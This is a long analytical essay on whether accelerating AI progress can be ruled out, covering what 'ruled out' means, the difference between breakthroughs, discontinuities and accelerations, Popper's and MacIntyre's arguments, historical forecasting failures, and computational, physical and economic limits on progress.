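# Can Accelerating Technological Progress Be Ruled Out? Unforeseen Breakthroughs in Arguments About Future Machine Capabilities

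## What it means to rule out an acceleration

Technological progress accelerates when some measure of a technology starts improving at a faster rate and continues to do so. Whether this will happen to artificial intelligence (AI) is a central dispute about what machines will be able to do in the coming decades. People in this dispute often resort to the claim that an unforeseen breakthrough could speed up progress, and that this cannot be ruled out. A breakthrough here means a discovery or invention that lets people do something that was impossible or far more expensive with earlier methods.

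The expectation of ever faster progress is older than the computer. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. Adams later predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge declared that such a moment, the "singularity", was bound to come. Vinge thought nobody could yet predict the technical route to it, and that this did not matter. Most people who invoke an unforeseen breakthrough today ask the listener to grant only that one might happen. How much this supports their argument depends on what "ruled out" means.

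### Three senses of "ruled out"

People say an event is "ruled out" in three different senses, often without noticing which they mean. The event may be impossible because it would contradict logic or the laws of physics. It may be possible but so improbable that a forecaster can treat its probability as zero. Or it may be safe to leave out of plans because preparing for it isn't worthwhile.

An example of a prediction about AI is "Before the end of 2028 somebody will make a discovery that doubles the rate at which AI systems improve, and the faster rate will last."

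Nobody can rule this out as impossible. No known law prevents it, and something very similar has already happened. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before they answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of ability. The best score on that index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason in this way. So the sentence is true in this sense, but the standard is so low that nobody can rule out AI progress stopping completely in 2027 either.

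It is harder to decide whether the sentence is too improbable to matter, because the answer depends on a threshold. Suppose two people accept a forecaster's estimate of 3 percent. If one ignores everything below 5 percent and the other ignores only what falls below 1 percent, the first will call the event ruled out and the second will not.

Whether a plan can leave out an unlikely event depends on the stakes as well as the probability. Leaving it out makes sense when *p* × *L* is smaller than *C*, where *p* is the probability of the event, *L* is the loss that preparation would prevent if the event happened, and *C* is the cost of preparing. At a probability of 3 percent, a firm should not spend $1 million to avoid a loss of $10 million, because the expected benefit is only $300,000. A government should spend the same amount to avoid a loss of $1 billion, because the expected benefit is $30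 million. This calculation is crude and leaves out, for instance, the option of waiting and preparing later.

An impossible event has probability zero, so it is also improbable and safe to ignore. The reverse does not hold, and much confusion comes from assuming that it does. An audience may conclude that planners should prepare for a breakthrough just because a speaker has shown that it is possible, or that they can ignore it just because a speaker has shown that it is improbable.

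Some recent work keeps these apart. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) regards AI as "predictable in its median effects" but still calls for separate measures against extreme outcomes, including independent audits and kill-switches. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives a more concrete case in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgments are consistent because an early warning is most useful while the danger is still improbable.

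It also matters which event an argument rules out. In May, METR (2026) had criticized the argument in an earlier Anthropic report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. Even a good argument against full automation does not rule out such a speedup.

### Breakthroughs, jumps and faster trends

People who argue about future machine capabilities tend to confuse three kinds of event. A breakthrough is defined by what a method makes possible. A discontinuity is a single advance far above the earlier trend, and forecasters measure it by how many years early it arrived. An acceleration is a lasting rise in the rate of progress. Each can occur without the other two. To illustrate, suppose that a machine's annual score on some task has been rising by two points a year.

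| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough only | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| Discontinuity only | 10 | 12 | 14 | 44 | 46 | 48 | 50 |
| Acceleration only | 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 | 22 | 26 | 30 |

In the top row, the old method could never have scored above 15, and in year 4 engineers replaced it with a new one that could. That is a breakthrough by any reasonable definition, but the scores still form a straight line, so someone who saw only the scores would not suspect it. In the middle row, a rich buyer pays for one enormous machine of a familiar design. The score jumps by 30 points, then goes back to rising two points a year. In the bottom row, the number of researchers doubles and stays doubled. They make many small improvements, and the yearly gain rises from two points to four.

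AI Impacts, a research group that has studied sudden technological advances, gives a way to measure the jumps in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. It divides the gain by the earlier yearly rate and subtracts the years that passed. In its example, a trend stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year, and five years later a new development takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five, or a discontinuity of 95 years. The group calls a discontinuity of ten years or more substantial, and one of a hundred or more large. The leap in the middle row is 30 ÷ 2 − 1, or 14 years, which is substantial. The first fast step in the bottom row is 4 ÷ 2 − 1, or one year, which is too small to count as substantial.

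But the bottom row catches up with the middle one in year 17, when both are at 70, and pulls further ahead every year after that, because an acceleration gives a growing lead rather than the fixed one a jump gives. Someone who fears being taken by surprise should worry more about a jump than an acceleration, but the reverse is true for someone who cares where things stand in thirty years.

This bears on the best-known scenario of runaway progress, the intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research, and the better AI that results speeds it up further. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points out that this feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work.) Evidence that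 large jumps are rare therefore does not by itself count against an intelligence explosion. If the growth rate rose fast enough, though, people living through it might not care whether it was strictly a discontinuity.

At first, a jump and the start of a faster trend look the same. In year 4 of the bottom row, an observer sees a score of 18 where the old trend gave 16, which could be either. As a rule of thumb, AI Impacts keeps the old trend as its best guess after one discontinuity and generally starts a new one after two in a row. Readers of Anthropic's results had the same problem in 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that, from the public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change in the rate. That explanation no longer fit the data once METR added Anthropic's unreleased models to the chart.

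Reasoning models brought a one-off rise in performance and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It is less clear that one breakthrough was responsible, because over the same few months developers also began to use more computation for each answer and relied more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

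### Which measure speeds up

The rate of progress depends on how it is measured. The most important measures in this debate are test scores, research output, and economic growth.

Even test scores do not all show acceleration. Epoch AI examined four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration on three: its general index, an index of mathematical ability, and METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, which uses a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration rely heavily on programming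 and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may have accelerated less, or not at all.

The gap widens with research output. According to *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?*, a June 2026 newsletter, Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that by October employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive. Over the preceding year, the models' scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

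The last two figures come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR gave them very different weight. It treated the employees' answers, which came from informal polls, as very weak evidence, and noted that one person's gain is not a gain for the whole company, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The 1.9 figure is stronger evidence, though it too rests on tasks that are easy to verify, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

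Economic measures can also mislead. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized 8-fold in early 2026. Growth in the total sped up largely because Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year throughout, became a bigger part of it, while OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year. Productivity in the wider economy is evidence against any simple link between computing and growth. Fisher and Severini cite research on a productivity slowdown in most industrialized countries over several decades when computer chips improved exponentially.

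Whether progress is accelerating also depends on the scale used to measure it. A quantity that goes 1, 2, 4, 8 in successive years gains more each year, but its doubling time stays the same. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's time horizon before looking for a change of pace. This turns steady doubling into a straight line, so only a shorter doubling time counts as an acceleration. Two people can disagree about whether the same data show an acceleration because one is considering absolute gains and the other percentage gains.

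### Transformationalists and skeptics

Fisher and Severini, scholars at Georgetown University, divide the debate into two camps. Transformationalists believe that continued work on AI will profoundly change society. In the strong form of this view, the change is inevitable. The inventor Ray Kurzweil grants that each technology levels off in an S-shaped curve, but argues that a steeper curve always follows, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. In the weak form, the change is only likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom says it depends on whether present trends continue and whether superintelligence is technically feasible, and thinks both conditions probably hold.

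Skeptics doubt that AI can or will meet such expectations. Weak skeptics are willing to make long-run forecasts but use different curves. Theodore Modis, who has spent a career fitting S-curves, thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one for an endless exponential. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think long-range forecasts of technology have little meaning or deserve little attention.

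Strong transformationalists have no use for the claim that an acceleration "cannot be ruled out" because they are already certain. Weak skeptics, who trust a curve that flattens, are the most likely to deny it. Strong skeptics who hold that nobody can forecast technology decades ahead have to accept it, because they cannot then forecast that technology will not speed up. John Searle and Colin McGinn, whom Fisher and Severini also count among the strong skeptics, are an exception because they argued on philosophical grounds against the possibility of non-biological intelligence. Even if they are right, a machine without real intelligence could keep improving its test scores at an increasing rate.

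Fisher and Severini mainly argue that the camps disagree less about AI than about how technology changes. They trace the dispute to three questions: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognizable, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast, and what path technological development follows. They describe that path as a race between bottlenecks and the innovations that overcome them. If bottlenecks grow faster, progress stagnates. If the two keep pace, progress continues steadily. If innovations grow faster, each makes the next one easier, and the result is a singularity.

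The quarrel between Kurzweil and Modis supports Fisher and Severini, since Modis's early research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's best-known book and the two men drew opposite conclusions from it. But Fisher and Severini go too far in saying that these questions cannot be answered by scientific proof. Epoch AI fitted eight different curves to past results and scored each on data not used to fit it. One was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date, which is a singularity in the literal sense. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models scored best on the three measures that had sped up, with several upward-bending curves close behind. Measurement can therefore settle whether the pace has changed, but not yet which curve the future will follow, and answers to that second question still depend largely on beliefs about history.

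Five positions on unforeseen breakthroughs cut across the two camps. Some hold that nobody can foresee a breakthrough, because predicting a discovery in detail would amount to making it. Others hold that limits on resources and ideas rule out acceleration, or at least make it too improbable to matter. Many forecasters argue that breakthroughs are frequent enough to average out, so long-run trends already include them. A number of AI researchers believe that present methods lack one essential ingredient, and that future progress depends on when somebody finds it. Others expect machines to speed up their own improvement, with or without an outside breakthrough.

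In December 2026 the strongest AI models can carry out long software projects with little supervision. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and built a working operating system from an empty folder, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. AI has also solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. METR attributes most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI's help with research, although people still direct that research. Models have been weaker at learning from experience. In July Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test built on a complex board game, and the models of the time struggled to improve by playing it.

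## The case that breakthroughs cannot be foreseen

People who hold that nobody can foresee a breakthrough rely on a philosophical argument and on embarrassing examples. The argument comes from Karl Popper, a philosopher of science. He aimed it at what he called "historicism", meaning Marxism and other theories whose followers claim to have found laws of history that let them predict the future.

### Popper's argument

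In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper set out the argument in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
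5. So historicism fails, because it sets out to supply one.

McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates the reasoning with Thomas Malthus, the English economist who predicted that population would outgrow the food supply and cause mass starvation. This didn't happen, because people later learned things about farming, land management and population control that Malthus could not have known. People who expect AI to stall for lack of data or electricity are also forecasting a limit, as Malthus was.

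The argument depends almost entirely on the premise that the growth of science is unpredictable. Popper found this premise convincing in itself. If somebody knew today what scientists will discover tomorrow, the discovery would already be part of today's knowledge. In *Can we predict the future course of history?*, the blogger naimisha_forest applies this reasoning to the internet, arguing that anyone who had a clear idea in 1957 of what it would be and how it would work would have made the discovery then.

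Popper admitted that this is not a logical proof. In 1982, in *The Open Universe*, he published a proof that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. One scientist might still foresee what another will find. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he concluded that a whole society cannot predict its own future knowledge either. If any member foresaw a discovery, the society would already have it.

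Popper thought some kinds of prediction were possible. An economist can say what will happen if certain conditions hold. Astronomers can go further and give the date of an eclipse, because the solar system repeats its motions and almost nothing disturbs it from outside. Human societies keep changing without repeating themselves, so Popper thought anyone studying them should make only conditional predictions.

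He also distinguished laws from trends, and cited technical progress as a trend that people mistake for a law. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. By this standard, a forecast that the best AI scores will keep rising at the present rate must be conditional on developers continuing to increase their spending and on their methods responding as before. Predictions that the rate will double, or that progress will stop, must also state their conditions.

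### Predicting the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument in *After Virtue* (1981) with a conversation between two people in the Old Stone Age. One predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. The first person explains the rim, the spokes and the hub, and so invents the wheel, which means the prediction can no longer come true.

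MacIntyre concluded that the idea of predicting a radically new concept is "conceptually incoherent". Ballor, in *Tempering predictions of progress*, applies this to a speech in which Bill Gates foresaw speech recognition, touch screens and tablets that could read handwriting. Ballor points out that MacIntyre's objection mostly doesn't apply to Gates's predictions, because Gates was describing new combinations of ideas that engineers already had. Much of what people call a breakthrough is a new combination of existing ideas, and MacIntyre's argument does not show that breakthroughs of this kind are unforeseeable.

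MacIntyre was mainly attacking the ambitions of social science. In *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972) he had already argued that the things social scientists study lack the kind of predictability that scientific explanation requires. Dallas Baptist University's *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, a teaching outline of the later book, lists three obstacles to prediction that MacIntyre saw besides new concepts. People cannot be sure of their own future decisions, rivals exploit each other's ignorance as players do in a game, and accidents happen. The rivalry is easy to see among AI companies, where redactions like Anthropic's leave outside forecasters without facts that others already know.

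### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected mistaken predictions in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) and sorted them into two kinds. The Fabius Maximus website reprinted the relevant chapters in 2017 as *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* and *Arthur C. Clarke: use your imagination to see the future*.

A "failure of nerve" happens when experts have all the facts they need but refuse to accept what they imply. In 1926 Professor A. W. Bickerton argued that a projectile could never escape the Earth, because each gram would need 15,180 calories of energy and nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive known, held less than 1,500 per gram. Clarke points out that the fuel itself does not have to escape, since a rocket can burn it close to the ground and give its energy to a much smaller payload. In 1941 the astronomer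 J. W. Campbell calculated that carrying one pound to the Moon and back would take a million tons at take-off, when the right figure was roughly one ton. Campbell's mathematics was faultless, but he had assumed a wasteful route and an acceleration so low that the rocket burned most of its fuel overcoming gravity.

A "failure of imagination" happens when experts reason correctly from the facts they have but don't allow for vital facts that are still undiscovered. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that astronomers would never learn what the stars are made of. In 1859, two years after Comte died, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed how to identify chemical elements from the light they give off, and astronomers were soon using the method to analyse the stars.

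Only failures of imagination support the claim that nobody can foresee a breakthrough, because in a failure of nerve somebody has usually foreseen it already. For example, the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and the American Robert Goddard had published the correct theory of rockets years before Campbell got it wrong.

### Flight, nuclear energy and superconductors

The three cases that people cite most often turn out to be rather different from one another.

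On October 9, 1903, two days after a flying machine built by the scientist Samuel Langley fell into the Potomac, a *New York Times* editorial suggested that a working one might take one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew 69 days later. At about the same time, the astronomer Simon Newcomb claimed in an essay to show that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry a person long distances through the air. He did not rule out an unforeseen breakthrough, such as a way to neutralize gravity, that might make flight practical, but he was wrong to think flight needed one of that kind. Clarke notes that the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. The Wrights still had hard problems to solve, above all how to steer, and they did so with gliders, a home-made wind tunnel and a petrol engine.

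Nuclear energy comes closer to what Popper had in mind. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He was right about the experiments he was discussing, in which physicists fired protons at light elements. A proton that hit a nucleus could release far more energy than it carried, but nearly all the protons missed, so on average the process consumed energy.

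The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard was in London when he read a report of the speech. He later said the answer came to him at a traffic light on Southampton Row.

 

Szilard's idea relied on neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered at Cambridge only the year before. Neutrons carry no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, every reaction could set off two more.

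Szilard applied for a patent on this chain reaction in 1934 but could not find the element. He had nearly given up by December 1938, according to Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986). Within weeks, Szilard learned that chemists in Berlin had split uranium. Enrico Fermi's team started the first controlled chain reaction in Chicago on December 2, 1942.

Szilard described the principle of the atomic bomb more than four years before the discovery of fission, and H. G. Wells had put atomic bombs into a novel in 1914. Clarke's view that no scientist could have predicted the bomb before that discovery is therefore too strong. But nobody yet knew whether any element would behave as required.

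It is also unclear how far Rutherford believed his own dismissal. In *Atomic Energy is "Moonshine"* (2011), the historian John Jenkin found that Rutherford repeatedly dismissed nuclear power in public but privately advised a senior British civil servant to keep an eye on the matter. The public remark is therefore poor evidence of what the leading expert thought.

Physicists misjudged what their own theory of superconductivity ruled out. A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature. For mercury, the first one discovered, that temperature is 4.2 kelvin, or about −269 °C. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes how the record temperature rose slowly after that discovery in 1911. A theory published in 1957 explained the effect, and physicists took it to rule out superconductors above about 30 K. In 1986 two researchers at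 IBM found a ceramic that reached roughly that limit. A related material passed 90 K in 1987, and by 1988 the record was around 125 K.

The 1986 material was a breakthrough that astonished theorists, but it superconducted at a temperature not far above the existing trend. The big leap in temperature came a year later. The 30 K limit was also less certain than it sounded. In 1968 the physicist Neil Ashcroft had used the 1957 theory to argue that metallic hydrogen might superconduct at high temperatures. In 2015 experimenters observed superconductivity at 203 K in a hydrogen compound under enormous pressure, apparently through the mechanism described in the 1957 theory.

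### Moonshine and fire alarms in the AI debate

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the story of Rutherford and Szilard to warn against assuming that human-level AI is impossible or safely remote. Russell says the release of nuclear energy went from impossible to essentially solved in less than 24 hours. This compresses the story considerably, since Szilard's idea was of no use until the discovery of fission five years later. Russell thought human-level AI still needed several conceptual breakthroughs, and he personally estimated that it was about eighty years away. He drew the modest conclusion that it would be foolish to stake the future on human ingenuity failing.

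Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The essay opens with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Of those who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky infers that a fire alarm mainly lets people react without looking foolish. He argues that nothing will do this for AGI, because respectable people will always be able to dispute the signs that appear.

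Yudkowsky argues that if the people closest to a breakthrough could not foresee it, outsiders have no reason to expect a clear warning. His essay cites Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years and flew two years later. It also cites Fermi, who was 90 percent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible and built one three years later.

Wright is the better of the two examples. Wright was plainly wrong, but a forecaster who gives an event a 10 percent chance has not made a mistake if it happens, since about one in ten such events should happen. The claim that warnings will stay disputable, however, has held up fairly well. AI companies now publish warning thresholds, which they did not do in 2017, yet METR could still say only that it was plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed one.

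### What remains predictable

Popper and MacIntyre show at most that nobody can describe a radically new discovery before making it. People who argue about AI usually want to know something else, such as whether machines will be able to do a certain job by a certain year. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions that some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build it. Forecasts of AGI also name a capability without saying how to achieve it, so MacIntyre's example of the Stone Age forecaster doesn't rule them out.

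The main objection in Mises Wire is that Popper's premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but do not know now, nobody has it now, but it does not follow that there will be any. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will fail some exam questions because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. That reasoning doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article accepts that unforeseen discoveries will probably shape the future, but bases this on past experience rather than logic. The objection is a serious problem for anyone who cites Popper as a reason to expect a breakthrough.

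It may be possible to estimate how often people will discover something without knowing what they will discover. Rutherford could say how long half the atoms in a sample of radium would take to decay without knowing which one would decay next. Similarly, Ballor says that radical innovations are statistically likely even though nobody can know what they will be. MacIntyre also counted statistical regularities among the things that remain predictable in human life.

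Breakthroughs are much less regular than the decay of radium, because they are few and differ from one another. A discovery can also change the rate of later discoveries, as a new instrument often does. Since nobody can describe such a discovery in advance, nobody can prove that the rate will stay the same. A forecaster may still judge from past experience that acceleration is unlikely.

### Breakthroughs that did not arrive

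Clarke turned his examples into a law: a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. A list of famous mistakes cannot support this claim about frequency, because it leaves out the times when such scientists were right.

| | It arrived | It did not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| **Leading experts dismissed it** | Powered flight, nuclear energy | Perpetual motion, cold fusion |
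| **Leading experts expected it** | Touch screens, speech recognition | Fusion power by 1975, machines able to do any human job by 1985 |

The failure rate of expert dismissals is the number that proved wrong (the top left cell) divided by the number of all dismissals (the total for the top row). Suppose three dismissals were famous mistakes. If experts were right in three other cases, their dismissals fail half the time, but if they were right in 300, the rate is about 1 percent. The stories about Rutherford and Newcomb cover only dismissals that failed, while systematic studies of forecasts try to count the correct ones as well.

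The bottom right cell deserves as much attention as the top left. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that scientists would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. Fusion had government support, a known physical basis and a working example in the Sun. In December 2022 an American laboratory finally got more energy out of a fusion reaction (3.15 megajoules) than its lasers had delivered to the fuel (2.05 megajoules). But the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, and commercial fusion power was still some way off. Clarke believed that people will achieve anything theoretically possible if they want it enough. Because he set no deadline, the delay in fusion does not refute his belief, but the belief is also little help to forecasters.

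In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrongly predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Superconductivity provides examples of both an unforeseen breakthrough and a failed forecast. After 1987 many people expected loss-free power lines and levitating trains to become common, but the new ceramic superconductors were brittle and hard to make into wire.

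If nobody can tell when a discovery will come, it may come next year, in fifty years or never. Anyone who concludes from this that it will probably come soon has added a premise and needs evidence for it. Yudkowsky says explicitly that the absence of an alarm does not mean AGI is imminent.

Even a modest probability can be worth acting on. Szilard recalled that in 1939 Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility". When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

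## The case that acceleration can be ruled out

Ruling out acceleration requires a limit that holds no matter what people discover. Skeptics have looked for such limits in the theory of computation, in physics and in the economics of research. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, concluded that continued acceleration of AI progress "cannot be ruled out". That conclusion is wrong if any of the proposed limits holds.

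### A proof that human-like AI is infeasible

The boldest attempt to rule out acceleration comes from cognitive science. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that nobody can create human-like AI by machine learning in a realistic amount of time. They expect any system engineers build in the next few decades to be at best a "decoy".

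Their proof uses computational complexity theory, the study of how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Theorists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*³. P is the class of tractable yes-or-no questions. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proposed solution this quickly, even if finding one might take far longer. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most theorists believe that P and NP are different, which would make NP-hard problems intractable, but nobody has proved it.

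Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia has an error-free supply of examples, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Any learning method is allowed, including those that nobody has invented yet, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. The program only has to clear a very low bar. Suppose that in situation *s* people might show any behaviour in the set *B*ₛ, out of a larger set *B* of possible behaviours. The program *A* is good enough if

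Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

where *n* is the length of the situation's description and ε(*n*) is a small margin. If people would show two of eight possible behaviours, guessing works 25 percent of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better.

The proof shows that a fast method for this task would also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had proved NP-hard in 2022. The solver gets random examples, each consisting of a string of bits and a label of 0 or 1. Either some short program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the solver must find out which. With a fast learner, this would be easy:

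1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as human behaviour.
2. Run the learner several times and test each resulting program on fresh examples.
3. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

Since Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, they conclude that no such learner can exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the error in the first step. The labels in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, including cryptographic patterns designed to look random. Human behaviour is much more structured. A chess player, for example, follows the rules. A method could therefore learn human behaviour well and still fail on the patterns that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard. The proof shows only that no fast method can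 learn everything, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy notes that the same proof would apply to ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs that a neural network learned to classify in 2012. It would even imply that telling dark pictures from bright ones is intractable. Since that task is easy, something must be wrong with the proof.

Repairing the proof would require a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. The proof would also have to account for the assumptions built into particular learning methods, which can make a task easy even if a blind search would be hopeless. Some human behaviour is unlearnable, since no machine can predict the messages a person writes with a secret random key, but this is hardly an obstacle to useful AI. Guerzhoy claims only that human-like AI has not been proved infeasible, and does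 not claim to have proved it feasible.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. A physical process on Earth produced beings that use language. If no physical process can do this tractably, then something exponentially unlikely happened here. This is a good reason to doubt a proof of impossibility, but weak evidence about timing. Evolution had billions of years and a whole planet to work with, and a process that is tractable in theory can still be much too slow for a company to use.

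Even a repaired proof would apply only to machines that imitate people. It would not show how fast machines can improve at chess, programming or mathematics, where they can succeed without behaving like people.

### How far machines are from the limits of physics

Physics sets firmer limits. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and draws 700 watts, so each operation uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. If we assume that one operation erases roughly a thousand bits, the chip uses about 250,000 times Landauer's minimum.

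Ordinary silicon chips will probably hit a practical limit long before that. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that such chips could become about 200 times as efficient as those then in use. If efficiency doubles every two and a half years, that limit is about 19 years away and the Landauer limit about 45. Engineers might get around the Landauer limit, because it applies only to computations that erase information, and a computer can in principle avoid erasing any.

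Physics also limits how fast a computer can run. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that one kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. That is about 35 orders of magnitude faster than an H100, though a computer that reached this limit would have to convert all its mass into energy and would resemble a nuclear explosion.

None of these figures limits how soon engineers could reach maximum efficiency. If efficiency doubled every year instead, progress would be faster until silicon chips reached the 200-fold limit, in under eight years. The figures also don't rule out machines with human-level ability, since the human brain runs on about 20 watts.

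Funding may limit the growth of computing before physics does. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which combines hardware with better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply three yearly factors: 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms. Investment cannot keep growing that fast. Spending of $500 billion a year that grew 2.5-fold annually would reach about $120 trillion after six years, roughly the output of the world economy.

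If investment growth fell to 1.2-fold a year and nothing else changed, effective compute would grow 5.4-fold a year instead of 11-fold. This is a much better argument against acceleration than arguments about atoms or heat, because it concerns the pace of progress and applies within a decade. But it holds only if algorithms keep improving at the same rate. If they improved about 6-fold a year, that would make up the difference, and one of the estimates Genewein and colleagues cite for recent models is already that high.

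### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best evidence that progress slows down as a field matures comes from four economists, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They start from a simple identity:

rate of progress = research productivity × number of researchers

They measured progress as a yearly percentage. They counted researchers by dividing spending on research by the wages of highly skilled workers, so that money spent on laboratories counts as well. Research productivity is the rate of progress divided by this number.

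| | Computer chips, 1971 to 2014 | US economy, 1930s to 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| **Research effort** | Rose 18-fold | Rose 23-fold |
| **Research productivity** | Fell 18-fold | Fell 41-fold |
| **Average yearly fall in productivity** | 6.8% | 5.1% |
| **Rate of progress** | Steady at about 35% a year | Fell by almost half |

For chips, the measure of progress was Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That pace held for four decades, but by the end maintaining it took 18 times as many researchers as at the start. For the whole economy, the measure was the output that a given amount of labour and capital can produce. Research effort there did not grow fast enough to offset the fall in research productivity, so growth slowed.

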